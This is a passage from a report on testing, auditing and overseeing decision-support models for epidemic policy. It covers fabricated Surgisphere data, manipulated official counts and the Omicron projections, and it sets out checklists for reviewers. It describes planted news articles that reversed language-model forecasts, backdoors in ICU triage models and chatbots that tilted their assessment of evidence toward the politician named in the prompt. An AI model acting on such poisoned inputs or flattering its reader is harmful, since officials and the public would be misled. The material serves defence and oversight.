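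5. **Corrupted inputs.** Testers delete some of the data, delay it and add random errors. When Wang and colleagues removed 20% of observations, their model's error rose by 4% and the neural network's by 28%. With a two-day delay, the increases were 18% and 38%. Planted news articles and other deliberate manipulation need tests of their own. The agency should also find out what happens when the software can't read the language model's answer. EpiWorld substitutes a moderate level of restrictions, which could pass for a real recommendation unless someone counts these cases.

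6. **Silent live running.** The system receives live data and makes recommendations, which staff record but officials don't see, because they might start to rely on them. Memon and colleagues acknowledge that simulator tests can't replace evaluation in live use.

Silent running can show whether the system handles late hospital reports, how often it breaks its rules and whether its advice changes from week to week without good reason. It still can't show what the rejected policies would have done, but it does produce forecasts that staff can score. Suppose the system's recommendation matches the officials' choice in 16 of 26 weeks. Staff can compare its predictions for those 16 weeks directly with the outcomes. For the other ten, they enter the policy officials chose into the system's epidemic model and score that prediction instead.

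The silent period should last until the system has run through at least one rapid rise in cases and one peak, because six months with few cases would mostly show that it can recommend no action when none is needed.

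## Detecting manipulated data and evidence

The checks that catch accidents, such as late reports and truncated files, rest on the assumption that nobody is being deceptive. But people can tamper at every stage. Individuals can lie in a survey, institutions can publish false counts or studies, outsiders can plant news for an AI system to read, and officials can change what a system recommends. There are real cases of misleading survey answers, unverifiable hospital data, implausible national counts and altered results. The evidence on planted news and altered virus sequences comes only from experiments, and the news experiments were not about epidemics.

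### People who misreport their own behaviour

In a national study in Kenya, only 12% of people said they did not wear masks, but direct observation showed that nearly 90% did not. *Adversarial Data Modeling in Epidemiology* (Su, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites this gap as a reason not to treat survey answers as ordinary measurements.

An error that large could badly mistime a lockdown. Suppose a disease has an R0 of 3 and a mask cuts transmission by 30%. If 88% of people wear masks, R is 2.2, but if 10% do, it is 2.9. If people become infectious three days after infection and stay infectious for four, infections double every 5 days at 88% mask-wearing and every 3.4 days at 10%.

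Answers about vaccination are more reliable. Su and colleagues put the usual error at 5–15%, much of it due to slow or incomplete registries. People who lie may do so to keep access to a workplace or a benefit, to avoid a penalty, or because they distrust the authorities.

Su and colleagues model this as a signalling game, in which people who know the truth choose what to report and an authority that can't see the truth decides how far to believe them. Each simulated week has four steps:

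1. The authority asks people whether they are vaccinated and whether they wear a mask. Some don't answer.
2. People who do both have no reason to lie. Anyone else can gain something by claiming to comply.
3. Lying also has a cost. If the authority thinks more people wear masks than really do, it responds too weakly and R rises. The closures and lost income that follow reduce everyone's payoff, including the liars'.
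4. The authority compares the answers with hospital admissions, revises its estimates, and recommends more vaccination or masking if it needs to.

The comparison in the last step uses this rule:

P(state | report) ∝ P(report | state) × P(state) × e^(−λD)

Here "state" is what a person actually does. D measures how far recorded hospital admissions are from what the epidemic model would predict for that state, and λ sets how much the mismatch counts. Suppose the authority initially believes that half the population wears masks, that everyone who wears one says so, and that 60% of those who don't wear one claim they do. The probability that a claim to wear a mask is true is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 63%. If admissions are so high that the last factor is only a third as large for "masked" as for "unmasked", the probability falls to 36%.

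The table shows when R fell below 1 in simulations of 10,000 people over 26 weeks. The starting rates were 5% for vaccination and 10% for masking in the low case, and 15% for both in the high case.

| People who don't comply | Low starting rates | High starting rates |
|---|---|---|
| All admit it | Week 17 | Week 5 |
| Some lie | Week 24 | Week 9 |
| All lie | Not within 26 weeks | Week 18 |

If everyone who doesn't comply lies, all the reports are the same, and the authority has to rely on hospital admissions and its earlier beliefs. It can therefore still control the outbreak when lying is widespread, but only if enough people are already protecting themselves, and in the high case control comes 13 weeks later than with honest reports. The simulated authority could tolerate more lying as vaccination and masking spread, and the least early in the outbreak, when officials have the least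 other information.

The top row is best read as an upper limit. Su and colleagues prove that complete honesty is unstable whenever lying about masks brings any benefit, because a single liar gains the benefit and loses almost nothing.

The method also assumes that a constant share of infections leads to a hospital stay. If a new variant doubled that share, admissions would double with no change in behaviour, and an authority using the method could wrongly conclude that people were lying about masks.

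Su and colleagues tested the method on real US vaccination and hospital data to which they had added artificial distortions. When the distortions followed a pattern, such as people at higher risk misreporting more, the method's error in estimating vaccination was 21% to 72% lower than the best alternative's. When the errors were random, simpler methods did about as well. When the bias drifted over time, using the reports uncorrected worked better. An agency therefore needs some idea of how people misreport before it tries to correct the data.

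The easiest way to find out is to send observers. If they watch 400 randomly chosen people at markets and bus stops, they can estimate mask use to within about five percentage points. The agency can also make its survey anonymous, so that a lie brings no material benefit, although some people will still give the answer they think the interviewer wants. It should also follow up with people who don't respond, because in the simulations, increasing the share of non-responders harmed control more than increasing the rewards for lying, though the sizes of the two increases aren't directly comparable.

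### Surgisphere's hospital data

On 22 May 2020, The Lancet published a study of about 96,000 COVID-19 patients in 671 hospitals. It linked the malaria drugs chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine to higher rates of death and dangerous heart rhythms. The data came from Surgisphere, a small company in Illinois run by one of the paper's co-authors, the surgeon Sapan Desai.

*COVID-19 therapeutics* (Singh and Ravinetto, 2020) describes the almost immediate effects. The next day, the leaders of the World Health Organization's Solidarity trial, which was recruiting patients at more than 400 hospitals in 35 countries, paused its hydroxychloroquine arm. Countries including France, Italy and Australia stopped enrolling patients in trials of the drug, withdrew permission to use it outside trials, or did both.

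Outside researchers soon noticed that the numbers were implausible. Surgisphere claimed to have records of 4,400 patients in African hospitals, but the continent had only about 15,000 confirmed cases by mid-April, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. A company with a handful of employees would have had to collect records for 29% of all cases. The database also listed an Asian hospital as Australian. On 28 May, 120 researchers wrote to The Lancet about the data and the analysis.

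Desai's three co-authors then commissioned an independent review. They withdrew the paper two weeks after it appeared, explaining in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020) that Surgisphere had refused to hand over the full dataset or its contracts with hospitals. The Lancet's editor, Richard Horton, called the paper "a monumental fraud". The New England Journal of Medicine retracted another study based on Surgisphere's data. Pesquisa FAPESP reported that no hospital treating COVID-19 patients had admitted supplying data to the company.

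Solidarity resumed its hydroxychloroquine arm on 4 June, after a 12-day pause. Pausing was a reasonable response to a warning in a leading journal about deaths, but the British trial RECOVERY responded better. Within two days of the country's drug regulator raising the same concern with RECOVERY's leaders, independent monitors had examined the trial's own safety data and seen no reason to stop, so recruitment continued.

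RECOVERY's results soon showed that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths in hospital patients, and both trials stopped testing it in June. This doesn't vindicate the Surgisphere paper, which claimed the drug was dangerous without offering evidence that anyone could check.

Singh and Ravinetto conclude that officials should have the source of such data audited before they suspend a trial, even if a prominent journal has published them. They also reject patient privacy as an excuse for not checking, because the hospitals could at least have confirmed that they had supplied data.

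### A triage tool built on the same data

Surgisphere's data were also used to build a tool for allocating scarce equipment. The tool's makers said they had built it with machine learning. In April 2020, *COVID-19 Severity Scoring Tool for low resourced settings* (Wallis, 2020) announced that the African Federation for Emergency Medicine had developed the tool with Surgisphere, using data from 13,500 patients. It sorted patients by severity so that staff could quickly see who needed a ventilator, who needed oxygen and who needed neither.

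The announcement said that the tool had classified 93.6% of patients correctly in an early assessment, and had rated 5.7% as sicker than they were and 0.8% as less sick. These precise figures would have reassured a buyer who asked only about accuracy. Asking where the patients came from might have led the buyer to notice that Surgisphere was claiming hospital records for one in every 37 of the world's confirmed cases, which numbered about 500,000 at the time.

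The federation promoted the tool in 26 countries. It stopped using it on 5 June because nobody could validate Surgisphere's original data (Wallis, 2020, *WITHDRAWN*). Three days later, the company's COVID-19 web tools were offline (Offord, *Surgisphere Fallout Hits African Nonprofit's COVID-19 Efforts*). It is unclear how many patients clinicians assessed with the tool, or whether it harmed any of them.

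Bad evidence can also outlast its source. In April 2020, Desai and colleagues posted a preprint, a paper that no journal had reviewed, about the antiparasitic drug ivermectin. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* reports that the preprint gave a death rate of 0.7% with the drug and 18.6% without it. This would mean ivermectin prevented 96% of deaths, and an effect that large should have been enough to prompt an audit. A revised version, which compared similar patients, gave a death rate of 1.4% with the drug, twice the original figure.

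Offord's *Surgisphere Sows Confusion About Another Unproven COVID-19 Drug* reports that Latin American governments cited the preprint when they recommended ivermectin. Peru added the drug to its treatment guidelines on 8 May. The preprint disappeared at the end of that month, but Peru kept the recommendation until 12 October. An agency needs a list of the studies behind each of its recommendations, so that a retraction automatically triggers a review.

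### National figures that are too smooth

People who invent daily counts often make them too regular. If a country averages 100 independent cases a day, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 10, so most days fall between 80 and 120. Suppose a ministry instead reports 98, 101, 99, 100, 102, 99 and 100. Chance would produce a week that smooth about once in 40,000 weeks.

Dmitry Kobak, a data scientist at the University of Tübingen, applied this reasoning to official COVID-19 figures in the magazine Significance in 2022. He found that the counts from some countries, including Russia, varied less from day to day than chance should allow. The test is well designed because the usual complications of an epidemic, such as clusters of infections, rapid growth and weekend laboratory closures, make counts vary more, so they can cause the test to miss falsified counts but not to flag honest ones.

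Unusually smooth case counts can have causes other than fabrication. A laboratory that can confirm only 100 cases a day will report about 100 every day during a surge, and officials may spread a backlog evenly over a week. One smooth week is also weak evidence when analysts check many countries. Two hundred countries produce 20,000 weekly series in 100 weeks, so there is a fair chance that at least one will be smooth enough to occur only once in 40,000 weeks. Months of such weeks from one country are much harder to explain.

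Even a clear test result doesn't show who changed the numbers or what the true ones were. It could have been a minister or a regional clerk trying to avoid awkward questions. A government that leaves out the same share of cases every day would probably pass the test, because the remaining counts would still vary.

The test is useless if a government publishes nothing. Lawrence Were, a health researcher, told Boston University that some African countries decided as early as May 2020 to stop reporting COVID-19 numbers. An analyst can then turn to deaths from all causes, which a different office often records. If a country normally registers 1,000 deaths a week and now registers 1,600, but reports only 50 COVID-19 deaths, 550 deaths remain unexplained. Some of those people may have died of other causes, such as heart attacks they could not get treated, but the gap is a good reason not to fit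 a model to the official count.

### Planted news articles

Some AI systems search the news before they make a forecast, so anyone who can publish an article may be able to influence them. In November 2026, *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie) tested how far a single false article could influence such forecasts. The questions were about share prices, sport, politics and economic releases, not epidemics.

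Zhang and Stadie had a language model write one plausible news report of an invented event for each forecasting question. They placed the report among the articles that a forecasting model would read and compared the new forecast with the original. When the original forecast contradicted the report, the false report reversed it in 82% of cases on stock questions and 74% on the other questions. All five models they tested, each from a different leading developer, were vulnerable.

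Some forecasts change whenever a model runs again. A second run without a false article reversed 17% of the opposing stock forecasts. A genuine new article changed 22% of the decisions on stocks and a false one changed 64%, so most of the effect came from the invented event.

The false article has to reach the model first. A simple system that searched once found it in 17% of runs on stock questions. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading commercial systems from their published descriptions. These systems run many searches, which helps them forecast well, and the rebuilt versions found the article in about 90% of runs. But they searched archives of a few thousand passages, and the article might be harder to find on the open web.

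The attack barely changed average accuracy. The models were right about the direction of share prices 48% of the time without the false articles and 52% of the time with them. The table shows effects of the attack that don't appear in the average.

| | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Article pointed the wrong way | 50% | 15% |
| Article pointed the right way | 46% | 86% |

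The attackers had to guess which way prices would move, and they were right about half the time. Correct guesses improved the forecasts about as much as wrong ones worsened them, so an agency that checked only its average score would not have noticed that attackers were controlling its forecasts.

Epidemic forecasts may be less exposed, because most rely mainly on hospital counts. Systems that look for new outbreaks in the news, and language-model agents that search the web before recommending a restriction, are most like the systems in the experiment. The false articles had more effect on forecasts for the next 7 days than for the next 30, and officials usually act on short-term forecasts.

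### What the defences discard

One defence is to have a language model judge each article and remove the fakes. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, this filter removed 99.7% of the invented articles, but also 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of the genuine new articles used as a comparison. A model cannot confirm an event that happened after its training ended, so it often cannot tell true news from invented news.

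When four models judged passages one at a time, they flagged 98% of the fabricated ones and 46% of the genuine ones. At those rates, an outbreak-detection system that read 1,000 articles a day, one of them fake, would flag about 460 genuine articles to catch the fake one. The first report of a real outbreak is also likely to be surprising and to come from a single local source, so the filter might remove the articles the system is meant to find.

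Another defence splits the archive into separate parts, makes a forecast from each and takes the median, so that one article can affect only one of the forecasts. Zhang and Stadie combined this with the filter. The combination gave much better protection than either defence alone, but determined attackers could still get through. It also discarded 39% of the genuine passages and changed 29% of the decisions when there was no attack, whereas rerunning the unprotected system changed 9%. Each forecast needed 48 calls to a language model. The combination works only for an organisation that controls its own archive, not for a system that searches the open web.

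An outbreak-detection team should therefore use the filter to decide which articles people check first, not which ones to delete. In one of the rebuilt systems, a supervising model flagged weak sourcing in 29% of the attacked runs, but no rule required it to act. Zhang and Stadie suggest a rule that gives less weight to events with only one source. They haven't tested it, and for outbreaks it could delay a true warning. Calling the local health office would usually be a better response.

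An agency can rerun a forecast several times, leaving out a different article each time. If removing a single article changes the recommendation from "no action" to "close schools", someone should verify that article before officials see the advice.

### Altered virus sequences and patient records

Laboratories read the genetic sequence of virus samples, and software assigns each sample to a lineage, a branch of the virus's family tree. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Meiseles and colleagues altered sequence files so that a machine-learning program assigned SARS-CoV-2 samples to the wrong lineage. Chang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers on the security of medical AI and found no other attack of this kind on epidemiological machine learning, possibly because few people have looked.

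Assigning samples to the wrong lineage could delay the detection of a new variant. Suppose 10 of 500 samples belong to a variant whose share doubles every week. If the software assigns half of them to an older lineage, the variant appears to make up 1% of samples instead of 2%, and health officials see its growth a week late. Chang and colleagues warn that a few altered samples can do disproportionate damage when a group is rare in the data, as a new variant always is at first.

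Joe and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, in models for deciding whether a patient should go to intensive care. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss a backdoor because the model works normally until the trigger appears.

### Health codes in Henan

China used health codes on people's phones to control movement during the pandemic. A green code let people travel and enter public buildings, while a red code barred them from both and could lead to quarantine. A rule-based system assigned the codes, which were supposed to reflect each person's risk of infection.

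In June 2022, people who could not withdraw their savings from several rural banks in Henan province tried to travel to its capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. Their health codes turned red, although they had no known exposure to the virus. After a public outcry, the city's disciplinary body announced that officials had arranged red codes for 1,317 depositors. Of these, 871 were outside Zhengzhou and had scanned a location code for the city that someone had sent them. The city punished five officials, some of whom held senior posts in its epidemic-control command.

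The officials changed the output, so more accurate data or a better model would not have prevented this. An auditor could have detected it by applying the official rules to the recorded tests, contacts and journeys, then listing every code that didn't match, such as a red code for someone with no positive test, no infected contact and no visit to a risk area. An auditor can check a forecast or an allocation the same way, by rerunning the archived model on the archived data and comparing the result with what officials received.

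An access log would have shown who made the changes, but only if an independent body held a copy. The officials who ordered the red codes belonged to the organisation that ran the city's epidemic controls, and they could have ignored or deleted a log that only their own staff could see.

### Checks against tampering

In the real cases, most of the people involved already had a legitimate role as survey respondents, research partners or officials. An agency with a limited budget should therefore check its partners and staff before paying for protection against planted news.

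1. **Confirm where the data came from.** Before a study or dataset changes a policy, phone ten randomly chosen hospitals from its list and ask whether they supplied records. If a fifth of the listed hospitals never did, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will say so.
2. **Compare the size of the dataset with the size of the epidemic.** A company that claims 29% of a continent's cases should be able to explain how it got them.
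3. **Fingerprint every file on arrival.** Software can compute a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the file. Store the codes where the people who handle the data can't edit them. This won't help if the data was false when it arrived.
4. **Use data streams with different owners.** Wastewater samples, death registrations and random surveys are hard for one person to falsify together. Ten newspapers that repeat the same report are one source.
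5. **Compare cases with hospital admissions.** Suppose a region reports 1,000 cases and 50 admissions a week, and a month later 500 cases and 60 admissions. The ratio has risen from 5% to 12%. Less testing, a more severe variant or hidden cases could each explain it, and someone has to find out which.
6. **Check the admissions too.** If a fund pays hospitals that reach 100 COVID-19 admissions, count how many report 100 to 105 and how many report 94 to 99. A large excess just above the line suggests that some hospitals adjusted their figures.
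7. **Log every manual change to an output.** Record who made it, when and why, and send a copy to an outside auditor. Rerun a random sample of outputs from the archived inputs.
8. **Keep the suspicious data.** If a check fails, run the model with and without the disputed source and show officials both results. If the two lead to the same decision, officials can act while the investigation continues. If they don't, the rules for suspending the system should decide what happens next.

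## Reviewing a recommendation before officials act on it

Even if a recommendation has passed every check on its data, accuracy and origin, officials still have to decide what to do with it. A reviewer can stop an error at this point, before it affects anyone. Officials can also make an error worse, for example by treating a worst case as a prediction or by questioning only the advice they dislike.

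### What officials wanted from forecasts

Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, surveyed 143 people from 46 countries about how forecasts had informed COVID-19 policy, and interviewed 13. They found six main uses: choosing restrictions, planning reopening, estimating economic effects, allocating healthcare resources, planning vaccination, and projecting the epidemic. Forecasts helped officials in Malawi decide where to put treatment centres, and officials in Madagascar used daily forecasts to move ambulances.

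Many of these decisions were yes-or-no. One policymaker said the issue was whether to order more tests or approve vaccines, not how to interpret a detailed estimate. Another said leaders wanted to know whether things would be twice as bad, half as bad or about the same.

Officials did not always receive the numbers most useful for their decisions. The projected effect of interventions, which is the hardest number to check against reality, was the most commonly communicated measure (65%). The doubling time, which determines how long officials have to act, was among the least common in most settings.

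In high-income countries, 18 of 25 respondents said that an explicit statement of uncertainty gave them confidence in a forecast, compared with 3 of 13 in low-income countries. Knowing the modellers' earlier work was a leading reason for confidence at every income level. Officials may therefore transfer their trust in the person presenting a forecast to a new AI system that has no track record.

Christen and colleagues found that about 32% of respondents in low-income countries said colleagues had not understood the modelling methods, compared with 15% in high-income countries. The paper's abstract gives a wider gap, 47% against 3%, which its detailed results don't support. The true figures may be higher, because the study recruited largely through modelling and policy networks and reached few politicians. Officials and modellers also often had little time to get to know each other. *How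 does policy modelling work in practice?* (Hadley, Rich and colleagues, 2025) found that many countries' networks linking scientists to policymakers were put together ad hoc during the pandemic.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

The usual worry about human review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with signs from other sources that it might be wrong.

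In three experiments, with 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. But they may trust both too much, so these results don't show that people check an algorithm's advice carefully.

The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's term for following advice when it fits what you already believe. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about a social group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern.

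Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to assess childcare benefits, which led to racial profiling and false accusations against thousands of families, according to WHO's *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (2026). The scandal is a plausible explanation, but the second experiment's result could also have been due to chance or specific to people who aren't civil servants.

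These experiments are only indirect evidence about pandemic advice, because they involved stereotypes about social groups rather than beliefs about lockdowns. But if reviewers do go easier on advice they agree with, the errors they miss will tend to favour their existing views. Suppose 20 recommendations each contain a serious error, and ten of them match what the reviewer expected. If the reviewer finds 80% of the errors in the surprising advice but only 20% in the expected advice, ten errors get through, and eight of them favour the reviewer's existing view. A second reviewer with the opposite expectations, working separately, would raise the number found from 10 to about 17.

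### Officials' use of chatbots

The Dutch experiments tested a prediction. A chatbot also gives reasons, and it can adapt them to whoever is asking.

AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* examines Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. In response to a freedom of information request, his ministry said he had not used them in his role as minister. Redbox, a British government chatbot, had more than 6,000 users in summer 2025, but by October the government was winding it down as commercial tools replaced it. Very little is known about what officials ask chatbots. Britain released seven prompts by its technology secretary but rejected broader requests.

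AlgorithmWatch therefore wrote prompts of the kind officials might use. In one test, it asked which policy the evidence most strongly supported and named the politician who would read the answer. Replacing a centre-left politician with a centre-right one reversed the answer, even though the prompt included repeated requests for an evidence-based assessment. This didn't happen in every test, the tests were too few to show how common it is, and none concerned an epidemic. Still, if an adviser tells a chatbot that a briefing is for a minister who opposes lockdowns, that may change the chatbot's assessment of the evidence.

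A minister might consult five advisers and hear the same view from each because they asked similar chatbots similar questions. Advisers should disclose when a chatbot helped to form their opinion, so that the minister doesn't mistake their agreement for five independent opinions.

The WHO paper recommends treating AI findings as provisional and having people frame the question, judge the quality of the evidence, weigh the ethical considerations and approve certain steps before they go ahead. It also warns that relying too much on automated systems can weaken policymakers' ability to challenge them. The advice is sensible, but the discussion paper gives little detail on what a person should check before approving a step. The British response to Omicron shows why that detail matters.

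### Britain's Omicron projections

In December 2021, infections with the new Omicron variant were doubling about every two days in England, faster than in March 2020, according to *Ninety-ninth SAGE meeting on COVID-19, 16 December 2021* (2021). The day before the meeting, SAGE's modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O (2021), had summarised scenarios from two university groups. Both groups used conventional epidemic models, not AI. The government had already imposed mild restrictions called Plan B. The stricter options copied the first two steps of England's reopening plan from earlier in the year.

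| Policy | Peak admissions per day | Peak deaths per day |
|---|---|---|
| Plan B only | 3,000 to 10,000 | 600 to 6,000 |
| Step 2 (stricter) | 3,000 to 7,000 | 500 to 3,000 |
| Step 1 (strictest) | 1,500 to 5,000 | 200 to 2,000 |

The government kept Plan B and imposed neither of the stricter options. Deaths in England peaked at an average of 202 a day, a third of the lowest figure projected for that policy.

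The actual peak matched the bottom of the range projected for the strictest policy. If ministers had chosen Step 1, deaths would probably have peaked at about 200 or fewer, and many people would have concluded that the restrictions had worked as projected. An error in a recommendation can be much harder to detect if officials follow it.

### Why the projections were too high

Graham Medley, who chaired the modelling group, gave a House of Commons committee two main reasons in March 2022. Around 15 December, people had changed their behaviour about as much as in a lockdown, and Omicron's generation time, the time between one infection and the next, was shorter than the models assumed.

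At a given growth rate, a shorter generation time means a lower R. With Omicron growing at 0.4 per day, R is 5.7 if people are exposed for three days and infectious for four, but only 2.9 if both periods are half as long. Halving contacts would reduce R to about 2.9 with the longer periods and 1.4 with the shorter ones, so voluntary caution would slow the wave much more if the periods are short.

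SPI-M-O had warned that voluntary changes in behaviour could make a big difference in either direction. But neither group tried to predict these changes in its model, so the warning did not affect the numbers in the table.

Caution can explain why fewer people went to hospital, but not why so few of those patients died. About 10% of hospital patients with COVID-19 died in this wave, which implies a peak of roughly 2,000 admissions a day. That peak is a third below the bottom of the Plan B range for admissions, while deaths were two thirds below the bottom of the range for deaths.

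A reviewer could have questioned the top of the range by dividing deaths by hospital admissions. If 6,000 people die each day and no more than 10,000 enter hospital, the ratio is at least 60%. It had been 43% in England's first wave, 32% in the second and 16% in the Delta wave, according to Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell in *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling*. Some people die outside hospital, but that is unlikely to explain such a large increase in a mostly vaccinated population.

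The journalist Fraser Nelson publicised another criticism at the time, from the bank JP Morgan, which had noticed that one of the two groups, at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, assumed Omicron was as severe as Delta, although South African evidence suggested it was milder. This criticism was fair, but it didn't apply to the other group, at the University of Warwick, which had tested severity as low as 10% of Delta's. At 20%, the Warwick model still projected 3,000 to 9,000 admissions a day at the peak, according to a statement by the chairs of SPI-M-O (2021), so the severity assumption was not the only problem.

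The government's *Epidemiological Modelling Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) stated that halving severity would delay the rise in hospital admissions by only one doubling time, or two days. That is correct while infections are growing exponentially. But growth ends when enough people are immune or cautious, and halving severity then roughly halves peak admissions. If hospitals could manage 4,000 admissions a day, halving severity could lower the peak from 6,000, which is over that limit, to 3,000, which is under it.

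### Relying on one kind of model

Streicher and colleagues argue that the underlying mistake was to rely on mechanistic models alone. They would have added a descriptive model, which extends recent trends or adapts what happened elsewhere. Streicher had posted such an estimate on Twitter on 19 December, based on deaths in Gauteng, South Africa. Its worst case was equivalent to 295 deaths a day in England, much closer to the actual 202.

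One good estimate is weak evidence for a method, because many people posted predictions and critics remember the accurate ones. British modellers also had other methods. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* describes projections for England's Omicron waves that combined three groups of models, one of them data-driven. The combination was generally more accurate than the individual models, though less so around peaks and troughs. The criticism therefore applies mainly to the scenario table, but that was the document comparing the policies ministers were considering.

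South Africa's modelling consortium changed its methods after its early forecasts proved inaccurate. In the second wave, it stopped making model-based projections and instead developed measures to detect and track the wave. By the third wave, it was using mechanistic models for long-range scenarios and descriptive ones for short-term forecasts.

In mid-November 2021, before scientists had identified Omicron, the consortium projected that if no new variant appeared, a fourth wave would bring fewer hospital admissions than the third, even if people took no precautions (DispatchLIVE's *Covid-19 4th wave will bring fewer deaths, but vaccines crucial, say pundits* (2021)). Its report showed that large waves of cases could bring relatively few admissions, according to SAnews' *Vaccination 'likely to place SA on better footing' in 4th wave* (2021).

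The consortium had already added a hypothetical new variant to its model when Omicron appeared. It entered Omicron's characteristics within days of the variant being named, and early in the wave it told policymakers to expect a relatively low admission rate (Meyer-Rath, Hounsell and colleagues, 2023, *The role of modelling and analytics in South African COVID-19 planning and budgeting*). South Africa kept its existing restrictions.

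The comparison makes South Africa's modelling look somewhat better than it should. Omicron spread there first, so its modellers had local hospital data, while British modellers had to guess how well those data applied to an older population. Meyer-Rath and colleagues are also describing their own work, and "relatively low" is an easier prediction to get right than a number. The consortium's main model was also a version of SEIR, but British officials could have copied the consortium's practice of comparing the model's results with real-time hospital data and short-term forecasts.

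### Scenarios without probabilities

The British modellers' main reply was that they had never made a forecast. The table carried the warning "These are not forecasts or predictions", and the South African consortium used a similar warning. In PoliticsHome's *Why is Covid modelling so controversial*, Medley said his job was to provide "the envelope of possibilities from the best to the worst".

In reply to the defence that scenarios are not predictions, Streicher and colleagues argue that a scenario becomes a prediction once the government adopts its policy. This is mostly right, though the Plan B scenario also assumed that people would not become more cautious on their own, and they did. The defence is also weaker for a range of scenarios than for a single one, because the real outcome fell outside the range.

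The MPs were more concerned that the modellers had not estimated how likely each scenario was. Medley told the House of Commons committee that any estimate would be a guess, and that officials would settle on whichever scenario the modellers rated most likely. The committee's chair objected that ministers had to judge the probabilities anyway, and that an expert's guess was better than theirs.

The chair was right, and there is a way to address Medley's concern. Suppose three weeks of restrictions do 1 unit of harm, an overwhelmed health service does 10, and the restrictions would prevent half of those 10 units. The restrictions are then worthwhile if the chance of hospitals being overwhelmed is above 20% (1 / (10 × 0.5)). Ministers, not modellers, should decide how many units to assign to each harm. The modellers then only have to judge whether the chance is clearly above 20%, clearly below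 it or too uncertain to tell, so they don't need to pick a scenario.

Estimates can also improve quickly. On 17 December, Denmark's modellers published scenarios in which Omicron was either as severe as Delta or half as severe. By 6 January, they had compared both scenarios with actual hospital admissions and concluded that the milder one was more likely.

### What a reviewer can catch

A careful reviewer without modelling skills can catch an impossible ratio, an old date, a daily figure labelled as weekly, or a worst case presented as the expected outcome, as happened with the October 2020 slide showing 4,000 deaths a day. The reviewer can also notice a political choice hidden in a formula, or an option that nobody considered.

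A reviewer can't be expected to find a plausible but wrong parameter in a thousand lines of code, or to tell from one forecast that a model's intervals are usually too narrow. Tests before the review have to catch those errors. Omissions are also harder to notice than false statements. If a chatbot leaves out the one study that contradicts its summary, nothing in the summary will look odd.

Reviewers also have limited time. Someone who has to approve 200 allocations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. An agency in that position should review the allocation rule and a random sample of its results instead of requiring approval of every allocation. It can measure what its reviewers catch by putting known errors into practice cases.

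### A one-page review

Two people who expect different answers should complete these steps separately, then compare their findings. At least one must have the authority to delay the decision.

1. **Write down what you expect before you read the recommendation.** Add what evidence would change your mind. This makes it easier to notice when you are accepting advice because you agree with it.

2. **Find the assumption that drives the result.** Ask the modellers to set each main assumption to its best and worst plausible value, one at a time, and to report which ones change the recommendation. For Omicron, the list would have included severity, generation time and voluntary caution. If a chatbot helped to write the advice, run the prompt again without the minister's name, then with the name of someone who holds the opposite view.

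3. **Get an answer from a different method.** This could be a simple extension of the trend, the last wave, or a country where the outbreak started earlier. Two models that share the assumption from step 2 count as one method. If the answers differ by more than a factor of two, someone must explain why.

4. **Estimate the worst plausible error in each direction.** Write down the harm if officials act and the threat was small, and the harm if they don't act and it was large. Work out how likely the threat must be to justify acting, and ask the modellers whether it is above or below that level. Check what the action would achieve as well. The chairs of SPI-M-O reported that a short, sharp intervention would reduce total Omicron admissions by only a little over 10%, because most of its benefit came from spreading them out.

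5. **Ask whether officials can reverse the decision, including a decision to wait.** If infections double every two days, a week's delay means about 11 times as many. Against that, list the evidence that is due and when it will arrive. On 15 December, SPI-M-O expected good evidence on Omicron's severity to take four to six weeks, but by 22 December SPI-M-O (2021) had early estimates from South Africa, Scotland and England, though they were still imprecise. When both acting and waiting are risky, prefer a step that officials can undo, such as putting extra wards on standby, and set a date to reconsider it.

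6. **Record the decision.** Accept, change, postpone or refuse the recommendation, give the reason in two sentences, and sign it.

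## Monitoring a system in use and deciding when to suspend it

A decision-support system that passed every test can still fail later, because the virus, the testing rules and people's behaviour change while it is in use. By November 2020, the CDC's own checks had shown that reported COVID-19 cases fell outside its forecast ranges too often, even one week ahead, but it kept posting the case forecasts for about another 13 months.

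The CDC stopped posting these forecasts on 22 December 2021, according to Cramer, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The forecasts came from an ensemble of conventional and machine-learning models. Lopez and colleagues attribute the decision to repeated failures in later surges. In the last set posted, the true counts fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every forecast length.

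The CDC had measured the problem from the first winter, but staff would have known what to do about it only if they had had a rule written in advance.

### What to watch and who acts

Some signals arrive much faster than others. The table shows a workable way for a regional agency to divide the work. The duty officer is a named person who did not build the system and has the power to suspend it.

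| What to watch | When the signal arrives | Who receives it | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or odd data | Same day | Data reviewer | Hold the run, or mark the fault on the forecast |
| Disagreement within the ensemble | Same day | Lead modeller | Find the cause and warn officials |
| Overridden advice and broken rules | Same day | Duty officer | Ask why, and block unsafe advice |
| A change in patients or tests | Days to weeks | Lead modeller | Retest the model on recent data |
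| Misses by one-week forecasts | One to two weeks | Duty officer | Apply the suspension rule |
| Misses by four-week forecasts | Four to six weeks | Duty officer | Apply the suspension rule |
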